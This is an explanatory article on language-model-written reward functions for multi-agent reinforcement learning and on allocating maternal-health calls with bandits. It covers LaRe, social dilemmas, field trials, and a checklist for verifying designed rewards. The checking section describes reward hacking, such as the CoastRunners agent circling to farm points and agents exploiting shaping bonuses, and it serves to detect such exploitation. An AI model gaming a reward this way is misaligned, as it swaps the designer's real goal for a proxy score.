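In some problems, the only feedback is one score at the end of an episode, and the learner has to work out which moments and which agents contributed to it. *Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for this case called LaRe. It uses a language model to choose what to measure, then learns from data how much each measurement should count.

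The prompt describes the task and explains every number in an agent's observation. GPT-4o writes five versions of a Python function that returns several factors, each covering one aspect of performance, and then merges the five versions into an improved one. The system runs this function on randomly collected observations and returns any error messages to the model until the code works. For a simulated humanoid that has to stand up, one function returned six factors: the height of the torso, its orientation, how steadily it moves, the joint angles, the joint speeds and the force used.

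A small neural network $f$, the decoder, turns the factors into a reward. It trains on complete episodes, and its predicted rewards should add up to the final score $R$:

$$\min_f \left(R - \sum_t f(\phi(s_t, a_t))\right)^2,$$

where $\phi$ is the function GPT-4o wrote. In a team, the system predicts a reward for each agent as well as each step. The decoder and the agents' policies learn at the same time, and the language model plays no further part.

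For example, suppose two robots have to cover landmarks without colliding, and the factors are the number of landmarks covered and the number of collisions. One episode with 5 landmarks and 1 collision scores 9, and another with 3 landmarks and 4 collisions scores 2. If each landmark and each collision is worth a fixed number of points, the only values that fit both episodes are 2 per landmark and -1 per collision. If robot A covered 4 landmarks in the first episode, and robot B covered 1 and caused the collision, then A gets 8 points and B gets 1, which add up to the episode's score of 9.

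Two episodes were enough because the example had only two unknown values. In the real landmark task, each agent observes 26 numbers, which GPT-4o reduced to between five and six factors on average. These factors had an average correlation of 0.50 with the true reward, compared with 0.02 for the raw numbers. In a task where predators chase prey, the correlation rose only from 0.01 to 0.12. The error check was essential because none of the functions for the landmark task and only 20% of those for the predator task ran on the first attempt.

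Using fewer inputs also helps the decoder avoid giving credit for coincidences. Qu and colleagues describe a robot that has to find a hidden button to open a door. A light switch is closer than the button, so the robot also turns on the light in many successful attempts. A method that uses every observation may then reward turning on the light. A language model that understands the task would leave the light out of the inputs.

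The bounds on prediction error and regret provably shrink as the factors take fewer distinct values. The proof assumes that the factors contain everything that determines the reward. If GPT-4o leaves something out, the decoder cannot recover it.

### What LaRe achieved

Qu and colleagues tested LaRe on the landmark and predator tasks with 6, 15 and 30 agents, using five seeds for each. It outperformed all the earlier methods for dividing up a final score. Two of those methods, designed for teams, did relatively poorly, particularly as the number of agents grew. Agents trained with LaRe did about as well as agents that received the true reward at every step, and sometimes better. Performance fell significantly when the researchers gave every agent the average of the predicted rewards at each step.

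These tasks may have appeared in the language model's training data, so LaRe was also tested on a newly invented one, in which three agents try to form the largest possible triangle while avoiding obstacles. It again did better than the earlier methods and about as well as training on the true reward.

LaRe also did consistently better than a reward in the style of Eureka, in which the language model decides how the factors combine. A language model may identify that both height and stability matter for standing up, but not the right trade-off between them, which LaRe learns from the scores.

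In StarCraft battles, LaRe used QMIX, so it had to predict one reward for the whole team. It still beat the earlier methods on all three maps. But on a map with three types of unit, every method of this kind did clearly worse than training on the true reward. Qu and colleagues suspect that the units needed separate credit because their roles differed so much.

LaRe's objective constrains the total reward more than how that total is divided among the agents. In the landmark and predator tasks, the final score is by design a sum of individual rewards, so the decoder has a correct division to find. The score in the Overcooked kitchen is not a sum of individual rewards. If every onion that the supplier passes ends up in a delivered soup, the decoder can fit the scores equally well by giving all the credit to passing onions, all of it to placing them, or half to each. Urgun and Gungor's credit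 test suggests that some of these divisions would stop the chefs from cooperating. LaRe has not been tried on Overcooked, so how its decoder would divide the credit there is unknown.

### When the agents' interests conflict

In a team, assigning credit helps all the agents learn the same objective. In a social dilemma, each agent's best choice for itself makes the group worse off. A standard example is the game Cleanup, in which agents earn 1 point for each apple they pick and lose 1 point for cleaning a polluted river. Apples grow only if the river is clean enough.

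Suppose one act of cleaning produces five extra apples, worth 1 point each, which ten agents share equally. The cleaner loses 1 point for cleaning and gets 0.5 back from its share of the apples, a net loss of 0.5, while the group gains 4. Potential-based shaping would not fix this incentive problem, because it leaves the game's equilibria unchanged. A difference reward would, because it credits the cleaner with the group's gain of 4. But it replaces the agent's own interest with the group's. A designer who controls all the agents can do that, whereas agents that belong to competing companies would have to agree to it.

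In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) replaced the agents' rewards with learned ones, without using a language model. The agents play Harvest, a game in which apples grow back at a rate that depends on how many are left nearby, so agents that pick too many destroy the supply. An automatic judge compares pairs of complete episodes on a measure of the group's outcome, such as equality or how long the apples last. A neural network learns from these comparisons to predict a reward for each agent's actions, based only on what that agent can see.

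Agents trained on the predicted rewards came closer to the chosen social goals than agents trained on standard rewards, and learned to take fewer apples when apples were scarce. Changing the goal only required changing the judge's measure. Caftory and colleagues present this as a proof of concept because they tested only one game.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) used language models to write the agents' policies in Cleanup, rather than their rewards. Each model revised its program three times, each time after a test with ten agents. For each revision, the model received either the average reward alone or the average reward plus measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. With the extra measures, the group's total reward per step rose from 1.79 to 2.75 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs, and equality rose from 0.13 to 0.54. Total reward rose less for Claude Sonnet 4.6's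 programs, from 1.14 to 1.37.

Gallego argues that the average reward can be equally low with too few cleaners or too many. Sustainability falls when too few cleaners let the apples run out, and equality falls when too many give up reward while others eat. The model can therefore use the extra measures to work out which way to adjust. In a simpler apple-gathering game without this ambiguity, the measures made almost no difference to efficiency for either model. The ranges in Cleanup overlap (for Gemini, 1.16 to 2.57 without the measures and 1.44 to 3.49 with them), and each comes from only three searches.

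All ten agents ran the same program, and the model was instructed to maximize their average reward, so no agent could decide to leave the cleaning to others. The experiment therefore tests coordination more than conflict.

LaRe's predator task gives a more direct test of rewards that a language model helped to write, because one side's gain is the other's loss. Qu and colleagues trained predators and prey together, once with LaRe and once with an earlier method that predicts rewards from the raw observations. They then matched each method's predators against the other method's prey, and LaRe produced the better policies for both sides. Stronger opponents are useful for training, but producing them is a different aim from getting agents with conflicting interests to reach an outcome that both can accept. Kwon and colleagues came closer to this second aim when they asked for equality in two-player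 games, but those games were small enough for GPT-3 to judge every outcome from a short description.

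## Checking a designed reward before relying on it

A search keeps the reward with the best result, but a lucky training run or a mistake in the simulator can produce a good result as easily as a good reward can. Anyone who plans to use the winner should check it, roughly in this order:

1. Before the search, fix a measure of success that the reward's writer cannot change.
2. Read the winning code term by term.
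3. Compare outcomes under the new and old rewards for every group or agent, including those the request did not name.
4. Train the winner again on new seeds.
5. Compare it with alternatives that had the same search budget.
6. Test it outside the simulator, on a small scale first.

### A measure the writer cannot change

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the program circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, but scored 20% more on average than human players. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, which potential-based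 shaping cannot do.

Judged by points, the program was better than a person. Counting finished races would have exposed the problem at once.

To keep the two measures separate, Urgun and Gungor let the language model edit only the bonuses, and they chose the winning reward by points for delivered soups. They also divided their recorded cooking moves in advance, using 24 cases of invalid soups for the repair and another 33 cases, some with proper soups, only for testing. In the test, the winning reward still favoured starting and collecting proper soups, so the repair had not discouraged cooking in general.

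A health worker has no such counter, but she can write down her test before the search. For example, she could require that engagement among women under 20 rise by at least 5% and that total engagement fall by no more than 2%. A second language model is a weak substitute if it also helped to design the reward, as GPT-4o-mini did in Kim and colleagues' work.

### Reading the code

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each added shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit. A useful test is to calculate how much an agent could collect from each term alone in one episode. Suppose a boat race gives a reward of 100 for finishing and 5 for each target. A boat circling a lagoon with three targets would collect 15 per circuit, so after seven circuits it would have 105, more than the reward for finishing.

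Rewards for allocating calls rarely contain such loops. Their usual faults are a wrong feature or weight, which are harder to judge by eye. Behari and colleagues give an example from a request to favour the youngest and oldest mothers:

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Researchers' own | $0.1s + 2s \times (\text{oldest or youngest})$ |
| Model, before reflection | $4s^2 + 10s \times (\text{two oldest brackets}) + 17s \times (\text{two youngest brackets})$ |
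| Model, after reflection | $0.1s + 10s \times \text{oldest} + 14s \times \text{youngest}$ |

The average score for this request fell from 1.00 to 0.92 after reflection, even though the revised reward uses exactly the right brackets and looks better than the earlier one. (The square in the earlier reward has no effect, because $s$ is 0 or 1.) The averages cover 200 seeds and each formula comes from a single run, so they need not agree, but reading the code would not have revealed the drop.

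Side effects on unnamed groups also become visible only when someone simulates the policy.

### Hacking or a failure to learn

Measured cases of reward hacking are harder to find for rewards that language models wrote. The chefs that made worthless soups in Overcooked were exploiting the simulator's built-in bonuses, not a reward written by a language model.

Checking whether the task was done exposed flaws in two model-written rewards. Urgun and Gungor's first repair penalized starting incomplete soups and picking up worthless ones. The chefs then made no worthless soups, so the diagnostic looked good, but they delivered no proper soups either. Only the count of delivered soups revealed the failure. In CRAFT, the 2025 system for teams of robots, an early reward for lifting a pot offered up to 2 points for keeping it level but about 0.2 for raising it, so the robots could collect most of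 the reward with the pot still on the table. CRAFT's check on whether the robots had completed the step led to a better reward.

Neither case is clearly hacking, which requires the training reward to rise while the real result does not. If both stay flat, the agents have simply failed to learn. Plotting the two together separates these explanations:

| Training reward | Measure of success | Likely explanation |
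|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The reward is working so far |
| Rises | Flat or falling | The policy is exploiting the reward |
| Flat | Flat | The reward gives too little guidance |

Few cases of reward hacking have been documented, perhaps partly because of how the searches work. A loop that selects rewards by task score discards hacked rewards along with mediocre ones, and nobody needs to find out why they failed. Hacking is more dangerous where no task score exists, as with the health worker's requests.

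### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose 20 candidate rewards are equally good, and each gets one training run whose score varies by luck with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.9 above the true value. The winner looks 1.9 standard deviations better than it is, and choosing it has gained nothing. This selection bias grows with the number of candidates:

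| Equally good candidates | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 1.9 |
| 80 | 2.4 |

If some candidates really are better, part of the winner's lead is real and the bias is smaller. Training each of the 20 candidates on five seeds would cut the overestimate from 1.9 to about 0.8, but it takes 80 extra runs. Training only the winner on five new seeds takes five runs and gives an unbiased estimate of its quality. But this would miss a better candidate that had an unlucky run, so retraining the top three or four is a sensible compromise.

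Retesting a reward on new seeds can lower its score considerably. Urgun and Gungor's winning reward for Forced Coordination scored 128.7 in the search, but averaged 87.2 over five new seeds and 68.1 over another five. The search score was about two thirds higher than the average of those ten runs.

In the foraging game, the best candidates from the Eureka-style search and from the agent without the diagnostic both failed the two-seed test against the starting reward but beat it on average over five new seeds. Results varied so much between seeds that two runs were too few to reject either candidate with confidence.

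Ma and colleagues also retrained with each of Eureka's winning rewards five times, and Urgun trained new teams on GARDEN's finished rewards. But CRAFT's published success rates average the best three of five attempts, which adds selection bias.

DLM has no separate retraining step. This matters less than it would in Eureka, because DLM's language model never sees the score that Behari and colleagues use for evaluation. In *Balancing Act*, Verma and colleagues choose one of 20 rewards and evaluate it on the same simulated population they used to choose it. Their planner computes Whittle indices, so luck in training doesn't affect the result, but the chosen reward may fit peculiarities of that population, so a new population would be a better test.

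What to retest depends on what the programme will use. A programme that will run the trained policy needs to test that policy on new episodes, while one that will retrain whenever new mothers enrol needs to check that the reward works across training runs.

Search budgets matter for the same reason. A method that tries 80 candidates has more chances to find a good reward than one that tries 4, but also more chances to get lucky. Urgun and Gungor gave every search the same budget. The Eureka-style search used it for six candidates, while the agents trained four candidates fully and could use the rest for short trials. There is no record of how much searching went into the hand-written reward, although people usually try several versions before publishing one.

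### What a simulator does not know about a phone call

Running a simulation with new random seeds cannot correct an error in the simulator, because every run repeats it. A simulator of a call service needs estimates of each mother's chance of engaging next week, with and without a call. There is plenty of data on weeks without a call but little on weeks with one. Verma, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Evaluation*, report that more than 80% of the women in ARMMAN's studies never received a call. The researchers therefore group women who behave alike without calls, pool the results for those in each group who did get a call, and apply the pooled results to the whole group.

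*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) used 40 such groups, and a few still lacked an estimate of what a call would do. Estimates are rough even for groups with some calls. In DLM's data, about 1,530 women received a call, or about 38 per group if they were spread evenly over 40 groups. An engagement rate near 50%, estimated from 38 women, has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The simulator could easily rank two groups in the wrong order when their true gains differ by 10 points.

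A bandit can also spread calls unevenly. In the first week of Mate and colleagues' trial, the bandit chose women from only four groups, while a simple rota reached women from 20. A bandit's records therefore contain little information about the women it passes over, who may be the ones a health worker wants to prioritize.

The artificial call effects in *Balancing Act* came from a formula. The researchers added to each woman's chance of engaging without a call an amount drawn from a normal distribution, with mean

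$$w_1 \times \text{age} + w_2 \times \text{income} + w_3 \times \text{education}.$$

They chose the weights themselves:

| Simulated data | Age | Income | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.8 | -1.5 | 1 |
| Second set | 10 | -1.5 | 1 |
| Third set | 1 | -1.5 | 10 |

(A weight of 10 could push a probability far above 1, so the simulation must limit the values somehow, but the description does not explain how.)

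In all three sets, a call helps a woman more if she is older, poorer or better educated. A request to favour poorer women is therefore easier to meet in the simulator, while a request to favour women with little education is harder. The experiments are reasonable evidence that SCLM handles trade-offs better than DLM when both face the same assumed effects, but they don't show which women would gain from real calls. Repeating the comparison with the signs of these effects reversed would test whether SCLM's lead depends on the assumptions.

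A model with better average accuracy can still lead to worse choices about whom to call. In *Decision-Focused Evaluation*, the bandit did worse in a May 2022 trial than in the April 2021 one, even though the average prediction error was lower (0.345 compared with 0.382). Because the number of calls is limited, errors matter most when they change who is near the top of the list. Verma and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the predicted ranking of the top women with the ranking implied by their later behaviour.

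### Field trials with a fixed reward

ARMMAN's bandit has had several field trials, all with the default reward. The trials measure the engagement drop, the total number of weeks of engagement a group loses compared with its starting level.

| Trial | Women | Calls per week in each called group | Reduction in engagement drop compared with no added calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 23,003 | 225 | 32% |
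| January 2022 | 44,000 | 250 | Not significant |
| May 2022 | 15,000 | 175 | Not significant |
| Test of decision-focused learning | 9,000 | 300 | 31% with the new method, 10% with the old |

In the first trial, Mate and colleagues randomly divided the women into three groups. Over seven weeks, the group without added calls lost 1,944 weeks of engagement. Using the bandit to choose whom to call prevented 622 of these losses with about 1,575 calls, or roughly 0.4 weeks per call. Making the same number of calls in order of enrolment prevented only 101.

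The bandit differed statistically significantly from no added calls ($p = 0.044$). Its difference from the rota was less certain ($p = 0.098$), although Mate and colleagues count it as significant too. The weaker results in 2022 are another reason not to rely on the 30% figure.

Decision-focused learning trains the prediction model on the quality of the call list it produces instead of on the accuracy of its predictions. In their review of the SAHELI project, Verma and colleagues report that decision-focused learning prevented 560 losses, compared with 181 for the older method. Both methods used the same reward, so better predictions of who would respond tripled the benefit without any reward design.

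More engagement is still only a proxy for better health. Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, ran a trial with 34,453 women and surveyed some of them after they had given birth. Those who had received a call listened to more messages than comparable women who had not. Three survey answers also looked better:

| Survey question | Score without a call | Score with a call | $p$-value |
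|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking iron pills | 0.234 | 0.283 | 0.098 |
| Still taking calcium pills | 0.244 | 0.306 | 0.041 |
| Baby's birth weight | 0.766 | 0.836 | 0.008 |

Two of the survey's 23 questions passed the usual 5% significance threshold, and about one would be expected to pass by chance. Neither would pass the Bonferroni correction, a strict adjustment for multiple tests that lowers the threshold here to about 0.2%. The figures also cover only the first two of three cohorts, and the third showed no significant difference. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that women in the third cohort already listened more and had less to gain.

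The comparison may also favour the women who were called. The researchers surveyed only those who had answered the health worker's call, 3,469 of the 4,495 selected, but applied no such filter to the comparison group. Women who answer calls may be better informed anyway. Everyone compared had answered the survey call, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

### Testing a model-written reward on real calls

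No reward written by a language model appears to have had such a trial. The closest tests outside a simulator ran LAMARL and CRAFT on real robots. They show that a policy can work with real sensors and motors, but not whether a reward leads to help reaching the right people.

A field trial could randomly assign women to the old or new reward, with the same number of calls for each group. Detecting a 5-percentage-point difference in an engagement rate near 50% usually takes about 1,570 women per group. If only one woman in five gets a call, the average difference across the whole group shrinks to 1 point, and the trial needs about 39,000 women per group.

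*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* (2024) describes a way to reduce this number. The researchers run the same index on both groups and compare the women who received a call with those in the other group who would have received one. In the example, about 7,850 women per group would then be enough to test a reward against no calls.

Comparing two rewards is harder because many women would get a call under either one. Planners could compute both call lists for both groups every week and follow the women who appear on only one list. They would also need to track the groups not named in the request, and agree beforehand how large a loss would stop the trial.
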